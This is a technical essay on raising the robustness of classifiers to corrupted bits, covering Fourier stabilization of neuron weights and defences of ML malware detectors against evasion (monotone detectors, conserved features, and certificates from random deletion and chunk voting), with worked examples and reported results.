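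The right fault model depends on who can influence the hardware. For a sealed brake controller that runs only its manufacturer's software, the main causes of memory faults are wear, heat and radiation, so a random model is reasonable. For a GPU that strangers share, or one that runs untrusted programs, designers have to assume that somebody may choose the faults. They can use an error-correcting code that corrects more errors, or keep untrusted programs away from the memory that holds the weights. Isolation can make the random model reasonable again, so that an ordinary error-correcting code is enough.

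## Raising average robustness without adding bits

An encoder has to add redundancy before the input is corrupted, which is often impossible. Someone who writes a malicious PDF, for example, won't add check bits to help a detector. Without redundancy, no change to the classifier can produce a worst-case guarantee when every bit string can occur, but changing a neuron's weights can make it harder to fool on typical inputs. In 2021, Raviv and colleagues introduced a method for this called Fourier stabilization. For bit flips and erasures, this means replacing each weight with its sign, so that every weight is 1 or −1.

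An adversary with a small budget attacks the bits with the largest weights, because corrupting them shifts the sum the most. Once all the weights have the same size, no bit is a better target than any other. However, the equal-weight neuron disagrees with the original on some intact inputs.

### Chow parameters

The derivation uses the simplest Fourier coefficients of a neuron h. For uniformly random x, they are

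c₀ = E[h(x)] and cᵢ = E[h(x)xᵢ] for each bit i

The first, c₀, is the share of inputs labelled +1 minus the share labelled −1. Each cᵢ is the share of inputs on which the label equals xᵢ minus the share on which it doesn't. The output of the neuron sign(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) equals x₁ on six of its eight inputs, so c₁ = 6/8 − 2/8 = ½. By the same count, c₂ = ½ and c₃ = −½, while c₀ = 0.

These n + 1 numbers are called Chow parameters. O'Donnell and Servedio explain that two threshold neurons with the same Chow parameters give the same label on every input, even if their weights differ.

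Chow parameters also measure influence. Sort the inputs into pairs that differ only in bit i. If both members of a pair have the same label, their contributions to cᵢ cancel. If the labels differ, the member whose bit i has the same sign as the weight wᵢ must be the one labelled +1. It follows that

cᵢ = sign(wᵢ) × (the influence of bit i)

A bit that never affects the label has cᵢ = 0, whatever its weight.

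### Why each weight becomes its sign

Suppose we replace the weights w by new weights v and the threshold by μ. We want random inputs to be as far as possible from the new boundary in l1 distance, but only if they are on the correct side of it. So we count the distance as positive when the new neuron gives the original label and as negative when it doesn't. The signed distance of x is

h(x) × (v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ − μ) ÷ (the largest |vᵢ|)

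Averaging over all inputs turns each h(x)xᵢ into cᵢ, which gives

(v₁c₁ + … + vₙcₙ − μc₀) ÷ (the largest |vᵢ|)

Assume for now that the two labels are equally common, so that c₀ = 0 and the threshold term is zero. We can scale the weights so that the largest has size 1. Each term vᵢcᵢ is then at most |cᵢ|, with equality when vᵢ has size 1 and the same sign as cᵢ. For any bit that matters, this is also the sign of the original weight, so we can find the new weights from the original signs without computing the Chow parameters. The best possible average is the sum of the influences.

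Without the minus signs for changed labels, a neuron could score well on the criterion without doing the task. Take a neuron with 101 inputs whose first weight is 101 and whose other weights are 1. Its output always equals the first bit, and its mean distance is 1. Replacing the weights by their signs turns the neuron into a majority vote, which raises the unsigned mean to 8.04 but changes 46% of the labels. The signed mean is still exactly 1, so the replacement is no improvement. The other hundred bits have no influence on the original neuron's output, so a designer would do better to set their weights to 0.

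The best weights depend on how we measure corruption. If we measure it by Euclidean distance, the best weights are proportional to the Chow parameters. If the adversary may shift every input value by a small amount at once, the best neuron puts all its weight on the most influential bit. Equal weights are best when we count the number of corrupted bits, as with flips and erasures.

### An example with four bits

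The neuron sign(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) outputs x₁ unless the other three bits all agree with one another, in which case it outputs their common value. Its Chow parameters are c₁ = ¾ and c₂ = c₃ = c₄ = ¼. Stabilization turns it into sign(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄). The table groups the 16 inputs by the first bit and the number of +1s among the other three:

| x₁ | +1s among the rest | Inputs | Old sum | Old distance | New sum | New distance |
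|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| +1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −2 | 2 |
| −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 1.5 | −2 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −5 | 2.5 | −4 | 4 |

The mean distance rises from 1.125 to 1.5, while the minimum falls from 0.5 to 0. Six inputs now lie exactly on the boundary, where sign(0) counts as +1. Three of them were originally labeled −1, so 3 of the 16 labels change.

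Average robustness has improved, but worst-case robustness has worsened. Neither neuron can withstand an arbitrary erasure, but the old one was right on every intact input, and the new one is wrong on three of them.

The improvement is smaller when measured in flips than in l1 distance. On average, it takes 1.125 flips to change the old neuron's output and 1.25 to change the new one's, counting the three changed labels as zero flips. Part of the gain in distance comes from the distance formula understating the old neuron's robustness, which can happen when the weights are unequal.

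### How many labels change

Raviv and colleagues prove a bound on the accuracy that one neuron can lose through stabilization. A simple bound of this kind follows from comparing the signed and unsigned mean distances. An input that keeps its label adds the same amount to both. An input at distance d whose label changes adds d to one and −d to the other, a difference of 2d. If every input is at least 1 from the new boundary, then

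share of labels changed ≤ ½ × (unsigned mean − signed mean)

The example seems to violate the condition, since some inputs lie on the boundary. Moving the threshold midway between two possible sums, as Raviv and colleagues do in *CodNN*, fixes this without changing any label. Here the threshold moves from 0 to −1, which makes the minimum distance 1 and the unsigned mean 1.875. The signed mean stays at 1.5, because the three changed inputs now count as −1 each. The bound is then ½ × 0.375, or 3/16, which is exactly the share of inputs that changed.

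After this shift, a parity bit would protect the new neuron's answers against any single erasure, including the three that differ from the original.

For a neuron with many inputs and a threshold of 0, the share of changed labels depends mainly on how uneven the weights are. If no few weights dominate, it is approximately

arccos( (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) ÷ √(n(w₁² + … + wₙ²)) ) ÷ π

Here are the approximate results for 10,000 inputs:

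| Sizes of the original weights | Mean distance before | Signed mean after | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 80 | 80 | 0% |
| Spread evenly between 0 and a maximum | 46 | 69 | 17% |
| From a bell curve centred on 0 | 20 | 64 | 21% |
| One in ten is ten times the rest | 26 | 46 | 30% |

Bell-curve weights gain most because the distance formula divides by the largest weight, which is about four times the typical one. The simple bound is useless for such long inputs. We can sharpen it because, for a given difference between the two means, the most labels can change when the inputs whose labels change all lie near the boundary. For bell-curve weights, the sharper bound is about 36%, and the actual figure is 21%.

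Changing a fifth of a neuron's outputs need not be disastrous in a network, because later layers combine many neurons and some of the changes don't affect the final answer.

### Setting the threshold

When one label is more common, we can't use the signed mean to choose the threshold. Suppose a neuron outputs +1 on 90% of inputs, so that c₀ = 0.8. Lowering the threshold by 1 then raises the signed mean by 0.8 each time. Maximizing the signed mean would therefore mean lowering the threshold until the neuron output +1 on every input. The same problem arose earlier with AND and constant functions.

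We therefore have to choose the threshold by some other requirement, such as keeping as many of the original labels as possible. Keeping the old threshold when the weights change can alter many labels. For example, a neuron with three weights of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.2 outputs +1 only if all three bits are +1. If we change the weights to 1 and keep the threshold, the neuron computes majority, which gives a different label on three of the eight inputs. Dividing the threshold by 0.1 as well, to get 2, preserves every label.

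Scale also matters for neurons with smooth activation functions. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary, so a neuron with a sign function behaves as before. But a smooth neuron's output changes, and the next layer was trained on the old values. A designer can choose a scale that keeps the stabilized neuron's outputs in their usual range.

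### Choosing neurons in a network

The method changes only neurons in the first layer, which receive the input bits directly. Later neurons receive the outputs of other neurons, and those are far from independent random bits even when the network's input is random.

Stabilizing the whole first layer may reduce accuracy too much, so the designer has to choose which neurons to stabilize. A layer of 100 neurons has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, too many to test them all. The neurons can't be judged one at a time either, because two changes that are harmless separately may together make the next layer's output wrong. Raviv and colleagues treat the choice as a combinatorial optimization problem and propose several approximate methods.

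One such method is a greedy search. It tries stabilizing each neuron in turn, keeps the change that gives the best trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and repeats with the remaining neurons. It stops when accuracy on intact examples would fall below a chosen minimum. For 100 neurons this takes at most 5,050 trials. Each trial needs an estimate of the network's robustness, and running a full attack every time would be slow, so a faster substitute such as the mean distance of the neurons is attractive.

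Neuron distances are only a rough guide to the network's robustness, though. To change the final label, an adversary may need to change many neurons or only one, and a single flipped bit feeds into every first-layer neuron.

### The experiments of 2021

Raviv and colleagues tested stabilized networks on three detection tasks with binary inputs. Two involved detecting malicious PDF files, using features from the detectors PDFRate and Hidost, and the third involved detecting hate speech. They attacked the networks with two heuristic methods, which search for harmful changes but can fail to find one even when it exists.

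Stabilization made the networks more robust to these attacks, and the gain was larger on PDFRate than on hate speech.

Stabilization also improved networks that had already gone through adversarial training. The two methods work at different stages, so a designer can use both.

A network's accuracy under these two attacks is an upper limit on its true accuracy at the same budget, because a stronger attack can find errors that both missed but can't undo the ones they found. To know how many of the inputs that withstood both attacks are safe, we would need a certificate for each one or an exhaustive search over the allowed changes. Stabilization simplifies the weights but doesn't provide a certificate or an exhaustive search.

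### When the inputs aren't uniform

The derivation gives all bit strings equal weight, but the bits of a real file are not equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they are not independent. In PDFs, some structures appear in nearly every file, and others nearly always appear together.

Stabilization can reduce even average robustness when the input bits are correlated. Reversing the signs of the last two weights in the four-bit example gives sign(2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄). For uniform inputs, stabilization still raises the mean distance from 1.125 to 1.5. But if all four bits are always equal in the actual data, the original neuron's sum is 1 or −1, and its label is always the common value of the bits. The stabilized neuron computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, which is 0 on both inputs that occur. It therefore always outputs +1 and is wrong half the time if the two inputs are equally common.

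The same derivation works for any distribution if we replace the uniform average of h(x)xᵢ with the average over that distribution. If all four bits are always equal, each average is +1, so the best weights are all +1. The sum is then 4 or −4, and both inputs are at distance 4 from the boundary. The signs of the original weights no longer give the best weights, because the weights on x₃ and x₄ have to change sign.

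Averages like these can be estimated from training data. Using them would make the neuron robust on inputs that resemble the training data, which is a different goal from robustness on random bit strings. Neither goal covers files that an attacker selects. The experiments show that stabilization can help in practice even though the uniform assumption is false, but it may not work for another detector.

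### Combining stabilization with check bits

If a designer can add bits, the same reasoning gives the best weights for the longer input. In a linear code, each codeword bit is a product of input bits, so it has its own Fourier coefficient. Raviv proved in 2021 that these coefficients give the optimal weights for any classifier and any code against an adversary who receives a uniformly random input. For flips and erasures, the designer needs only the signs of the coefficients, by the argument above. Experiments in the same work showed a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness on several popular data sets under strong attacks.

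In the four-bit example, the product x₂x₃x₄ has coefficient +¼. Adding it as a check bit with weight +1 raises the signed mean from 1.5 to 1.75 and also restores every label:

| Bits the neuron receives | Number of bits | Mean signed distance | Minimum distance | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stabilized, no check bit | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
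| Stabilized, with x₂x₃x₄ | 5 | 1.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Stabilized, with x₂x₃x₄ and a second copy of x₁ | 6 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |

All the weights in the last three rows are +1 and the threshold is 0. The five-bit version isn't guaranteed to withstand an erasure, because x₁ appears in only one position and sometimes decides the label alone. The six-bit version is the parity scheme from the section on check bits. It withstands any one erasure, and its weights also give the best average robustness for that code.

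Adding more products brings diminishing returns. The squares of all the Fourier coefficients of a two-valued function add up to 1, so the absolute values of any m different coefficients add up to at most √m. A neuron with m different products as inputs that gives both labels equally often so can't have a signed mean above √m. Going from 100 bits to 10,000 raises this limit only from 10 to 100. The code that sends every product is exponentially long.

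### Later work

Fourier analysis has also helped explain the robustness that networks have without being adjusted for it. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) studies networks of neurons that add up their input over time, gradually lose what they have accumulated, and fire when the total passes a threshold. It proves that if such a network has random parameters and n input bits, and n is large enough, then changing on the order of √n input bits leaves the output the same with high probability.

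It also proves that these networks are biased toward functions with most of their Fourier weight on products of few bits. Such products are less sensitive to damage, since flipping one random bit of n changes a product of k bits with probability only k/n. In its experiments, training tended to make the networks more stable on average. Stabilization deliberately changes the weights of an already trained network to achieve a similar effect.

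## Malware detection: an adversary who writes the input

Raviv and colleagues hold that average-case robustness suits malware detection better than a worst-case guarantee does. We can argue for this view from how attackers work and what defenders lose, even though a malware author chooses both the input and the corruption, which seems to call for a worst-case guarantee.

### The case for the average

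The one-erasure proof shows that a bad input exists, but that input may be useless to an attacker, because most bit strings aren't working programs. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker who edits a malicious file until the detector labels it harmless, while keeping its malicious behaviour. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that people who rent malware may not have its source code, which some edits require.

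The defender's losses depend on how many malicious files get through, so the share of malware caught is a natural measure. The robustness tests in a 2025 competition for Android malware detectors ranked detectors by the share they still caught under attack, provided that they flagged at most 1% of harmless apps, according to *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025).

Detectors also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. DeepTrust, which won the competition, missed 22% of unaltered malware. An organisation can tolerate some misses if it has other defences, such as running suspicious programs in an isolated environment to see what they do.

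This argument supports averaging over the malware in circulation while assuming worst-case edits to each program. It doesn't support Fourier stabilization's averaging over uniformly random bit strings. Because the files in circulation change, an average over past files may also be a poor guide to performance on future ones. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *DRSM* that a detector with 98.91% accuracy on test files from an older collection wrongly flagged 12.22% of the harmless programs they gathered in 2022.

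### When the attacker can keep trying

Suppose 1% of malicious programs get past a detector. An attacker who tries programs at random needs 100 attempts on average to find one that does, and has a 99% chance of finding one within 459 attempts. One may be enough, because the attacker can send the same file to every victim. The detector may then stop none of the copies that victims receive, even though it stops 99% of malicious programs.

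Automated searches make such attempts easy. Tong and colleagues ran an attack that tested up to 960 variants of each malicious PDF. The attack got 84 of 100 files past one detector and 98 past another.

This objection has several replies. A detector that flags a program tends to flag its variants too, because they share the features that made it flag the original. A defender can limit how often strangers query the detector, although this doesn't stop an attacker who has a copy of it. An attacker's success may also be short-lived. Once somebody identifies the file, antivirus software can block exact copies by their hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, and the attacker has to find another variant.

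These replies make searching harder, but they don't make the input random. The right measure depends on what the attacker needs. If each attacker has to get one particular program past the detector, the average describes how often they succeed as a group. An attacker who can use any program that steals passwords can pick the one that is easiest to disguise, so the worst case matters more.

### Why check bits don't help

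Check bits help only if a trusted encoder adds them before the corruption, but here the attacker writes the whole file. If the detector added a parity bit on arrival, it would always match the altered file. Requiring software authors to add the bit wouldn't help either, because a malware author can compute it too.

A digital signature, as in the construction by Garg and colleagues, is much harder to fake. A legitimate publisher signs a program before any attacker sees it, and so acts as the trusted encoder that malware detection otherwise lacks. An attacker who alters the program can remove the signature, but its removal can be a warning sign. Gimenez and colleagues include it among their detector's features.

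Signatures protect only signed software, so the detector still has to classify any new unsigned program that an attacker writes. Blocking all unsigned programs would stop these attacks, but it would also block harmless programs. A valid signature shows who signed a program and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the program is harmless.

### Features that malware can't do without

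Even without a trusted encoder, a detector can rely on parts of a file that the attacker can't freely change. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious behaviour. For example, a PDF that attacks its reader through an embedded script needs the structure that holds the script.

They studied four versions of PDF detectors. SL2013 and Hidost record which structures occur in a file, and two versions of PDFRate use its content and metadata. Tong and colleagues retrained the detectors in two ways: on feature lists that they had altered directly, and on real malicious files that an attack had altered. They then measured how many of 100 malicious PDFs the detector still caught when the same attack altered those files:

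| Detector | Original | Retrained on altered features | Retrained on altered files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate, binary features | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Altering features directly is much easier than producing working files, but training on altered features prepared SL2013 and Hidost poorly for a real attack. Tong and colleagues narrowed the gap substantially by keeping the conserved features fixed during this training. Detectors trained on altered features also held up against several other attacks, while those trained on one real attack were fragile against the rest.

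Ordinary statistics can't identify conserved features. A missing author name may be a strong sign of malware, but only because attackers don't bother to fill it in. A conserved feature may be just as common in harmless files, so a detector that used nothing else could raise many false alarms. If the detector also uses other features, the attacker can still change those.

### Detectors that added content can't fool

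Attackers often add harmless-looking content to a program because removing parts could break it. Suppose a detector adds 3 points for a suspicious feature, subtracts 1 for each harmless one, and flags any file with a positive score. Adding three harmless features to a file with one suspicious feature brings its score to 0, so the detector no longer flags it. If no feature subtracted points, adding features could never lower the score. A detector with this property is called monotone.

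A monotone detector gives a worst-case guarantee without redundancy. The one-erasure proof relies on a corruption that can make a malicious input look the same as a harmless one. If the attacker can only change 0s to 1s, every file that a monotone detector flags stays flagged, however many bits change. The guarantee doesn't cover malware that the detector misses before any change. If adding a feature can make a malicious program harmless, a monotone detector must also misclassify some uncorrupted programs.

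Gimenez and colleagues extend this to any set of edits. Let φ(P) be the list of features for program P, and let f be the detector's score. If no available edit lowers any feature, and raising a feature never lowers f, then every edited version P′ satisfies

f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P))

They also prove a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one. One way to see this is to use the detector's own verdict as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. If the detector is robust, no available edit can lower that feature. This construction doesn't help find a robust detector, because it assumes we already have one.

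Monotone detectors have usually been less accurate because harmless features can't count in a program's favour. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a drop of about 13% in the detection rate for an early monotone detector from *Adversarially robust malware detection using monotonic classification* (Íncer Romeo, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018).

Gimenez and colleagues compared several detectors of Windows malware. One set of features was EMBER, a standard collection of more than 2,000, and the other was a set of 40 that they had chosen because attackers would find them hard to reduce. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The last column shows the share of 200 detected malicious files that remained detected after eight attacks:

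| Detector | Features | Ranking score | Still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | EMBER | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Monotone decision trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Monotone decision trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Random forest | EMBER features that no known attack lowered | 95.2% | 100% |

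The monotone trees did badly on EMBER because some of its features are proportions. Adding text to a file can lower a particular character's share of the file's text.

Gimenez and colleagues' method, ERDALT, learns feature combinations that attacks can't lower. For example, if an attacker replaces one system call with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls by 1 and the count of the second rises by 1, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT learns such sums from examples of altered files and passes them to a monotone network.

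ERDALT learned from 1,033 altered files, which can't cover everything an attacker might do, and Gimenez and colleagues claim only empirical robustness. It would be provably robust if the training examples included every change that an edit could make to the features. The effects of successive edits add up, so if no single edit lowers a combined feature, no series of edits can. In their tests, a random forest that simply left out the features that known attacks had lowered did better than ERDALT on both measures. The forest's 100% result isn't a guarantee either. With no failures in 200 files, we can be 95% confident only that these attacks would succeed on fewer than 1.5% of similar files.

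Herzog and colleagues reduce the downside of monotonicity with a detector called MalSets. It extracts text strings from an Android app, such as permission names, and converts each one into a list of numbers. It then keeps the largest value in each position across all the lists. If one string gives (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.2, 0.3), the result is (0.9, 0.3). Adding strings can't lower these maximums, and the final stage of the detector is monotone.

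MalSets can also process strings that it never saw during training, which matters because 85% of the distinct strings in the test period were new. None of the five types of attack in the study made MalSets miss malware it had detected before the attack, and it kept the best balance of missed malware and false alarms under attack. The guarantee covers only additions. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also remove or disguise content, but leave those edits out of scope.

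### Certificates from random deletion

A certificate can cover removals as well as additions if it limits their number. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes many copies of a file and deletes most of the bytes from each at random. A detector trained on such fragments classifies every copy, and the file gets the most common label. The certificate covers any combination of inserted, deleted and replaced bytes up to a certain total.

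Suppose each byte disappears with probability p and the attacker replaces r bytes. With probability pʳ, all the replaced bytes disappear, and what remains is the same as if the attacker had done nothing. The attack can therefore lower the winning label's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. If that share was originally μ, the label is safe whenever

μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½

Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for insertions and deletions. Their proof uses the longest sequence of bytes that the original and altered files have in common. Classifying every possible fragment would take too long, so they estimate μ from a random sample, which gives each certificate a small chance of being wrong.

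At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a file needs about 97.4% of the votes to be certified against 128 edits. The detector's certified accuracy, the share of test files it both classified correctly and certified at this level, was 91%.

The formula also limits how many edits a certificate can cover. Even if every vote agrees, pʳ must be at least ½. On one of the two data sets, the median certificate nearly reached this limit:

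| Bytes deleted | Accuracy on intact files | Median edits certified | Most the formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | None | None |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

A larger guarantee therefore requires deleting more of the file, which eventually makes the file too hard to recognise. On the second data set, certifying a median of 68 edits reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

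The defender can strengthen the guarantee for malicious files by requiring fewer votes to call a file malicious. This raised the median certificate for malicious files to as many as 582 edits without reducing accuracy. According to the formula, a certificate that large is possible only if about 5% of the votes are enough for a malicious verdict. The guarantee for harmless files becomes weaker, but attackers have little reason to make those files look malicious.

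These budgets are small for malware. A median of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a file, and four of the six attacks that Huang and colleagues tested made far more edits than the certificates covered. They defend the measure by arguing that larger changes take attackers more work. Gimenez and colleagues disagree. They argue that an attacker loses little by changing many bytes of a program, because nobody looks at them. Still, four of the six attacks succeeded least often against random deletion, even though most of them exceeded its certified budget.

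In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) delete a larger share of each input the longer it is, because longer inputs can lose more and still be recognisable. This raised the average certified number of edits by more than 50% on text classification, but they did not test it on malware.

### Certificates from voting over chunks

DRSM divides a file into chunks instead of deleting random bytes. The detector classifies each chunk separately, and the majority decides. An attacker who overwrites one continuous block no longer than a chunk can alter at most two chunks, and so change at most two votes. If six of eight chunks are labelled malicious, changing two votes produces a tie, which DRSM counts as malicious, so the file is certified. DRSM doesn't need sampling because the detector can classify every chunk.

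Saha and colleagues used files of up to 2 MB and reported these results for attacks that affect at most two chunks:

| Chunks | Approximate largest block covered | Accuracy on intact files | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | None | 98.61% | None |
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.18% | 12.20% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.79% | 40.85% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.30% | 49.17% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.24% | 53.97% |

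Accuracy on intact files falls as the chunks get smaller, because each chunk contains less evidence. Certified accuracy rises, but partly because each certificate has to cover a smaller attack.

The certified blocks are thousands of times larger than the budgets for random deletion, but all the changes must be in one place. Three changed bytes in three different chunks can break the guarantee. Saha and colleagues also include insertions in their threat model, but an insertion near the start can shift every later byte and so change many chunks. The bound of two chunks holds for overwriting and for content added at the end.

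*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) takes a similar approach and gives separate certificates for overwritten blocks and for insertions.

DRSM also helped against some attacks that its certificates don't cover. One attack that changes code throughout the file succeeded 89.5% of the time against the undivided detector, but between 1% and 42% of the time against DRSM, depending on the number of chunks. Saha and colleagues didn't test an attacker who deliberately alters every chunk.

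### What the certificates leave out

These certificates are compatible with the one-bit impossibility because they don't cover every file. Suppose someone changes a malicious file into a harmless one, a byte at a time, and a detector that uses random deletion at a rate of 99.5% labels each version. Each step changes the share of malicious votes by at most half a percentage point. If the label changes when the share drops below 50%, the last file labelled malicious has a share below 50.5%, which is too low to certify it against even one edit.

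Each certificate is therefore a worst-case guarantee for one file, while certified accuracy is an average-case measure, a lower bound on the share of random files that remain correctly classified under any attack within the budget. If 9% of files have no certificate at a given budget, an attacker who picks files at random finds an uncertified one after about 11 attempts on average. Some uncertified files may still withstand every attack within the budget, since the absence of a certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists. The 91% of files with certificates also includes harmless ones, but a defender needs to know the certified share of malware.

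A certificate is valid only if its proof matches the detector. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) set random groups of features to zero, add noise to about a tenth of the remaining features and take a majority vote. Accuracy on intact files was 99.81%, slightly above the 99.75% of an ordinary detector. However, the proof behind their formula for the certified distance assumes noise on every feature, so it doesn't apply to their method.

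The main test by Giri and colleagues was also mild. An automatic tool rewrote the malicious files, but the ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of them, compared with 99.86% for the new one. A large difference appeared only when the researchers also corrupted features at random, which tests robustness to random noise rather than to an adversary.

### Changing features and changing files

Many tests alter a program's list of features without checking whether a working program could have that list. The 2025 Android competition tested detectors this way and also with real app files. The detectors trained on apps from 2017 to 2019, and the test used 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. These are the shares of malware they caught:

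| Detector | Unaltered | 25 features changed | 100 features changed | Real files, up to 100 features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, a linear detector | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 3.8% |
| SecSVM, a linear detector with more even weights | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |

SecSVM, like Fourier stabilization, evens out the classifier's weights. This lowered detection of unaltered malware by two percentage points and raised detection after 25 changes from 0.5% to 15%, but it provided little protection against 100 changes.

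DeepTrust uses neural networks that have learned to recognise malware in different ways. It checks their outputs in a fixed order, and the first network to meet a preset condition determines the score. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that this makes an attacker's search harder, because changes that fool one network may not fool the next. DeepTrust has no certificate of robustness, and 100 feature changes reduced detection by about three quarters.

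DeepTrust lost less than one percentage point when attackers made the same number of changes by altering real files. This may be partly because real programs limit which features can change together. But these attackers also had less information. Those who altered features directly knew which features the detector used and could query its scores without limit, while those who altered files knew neither the detector nor its features. The 77.7% therefore doesn't show how DeepTrust would perform against someone who has a copy of it and can test real files until one passes.
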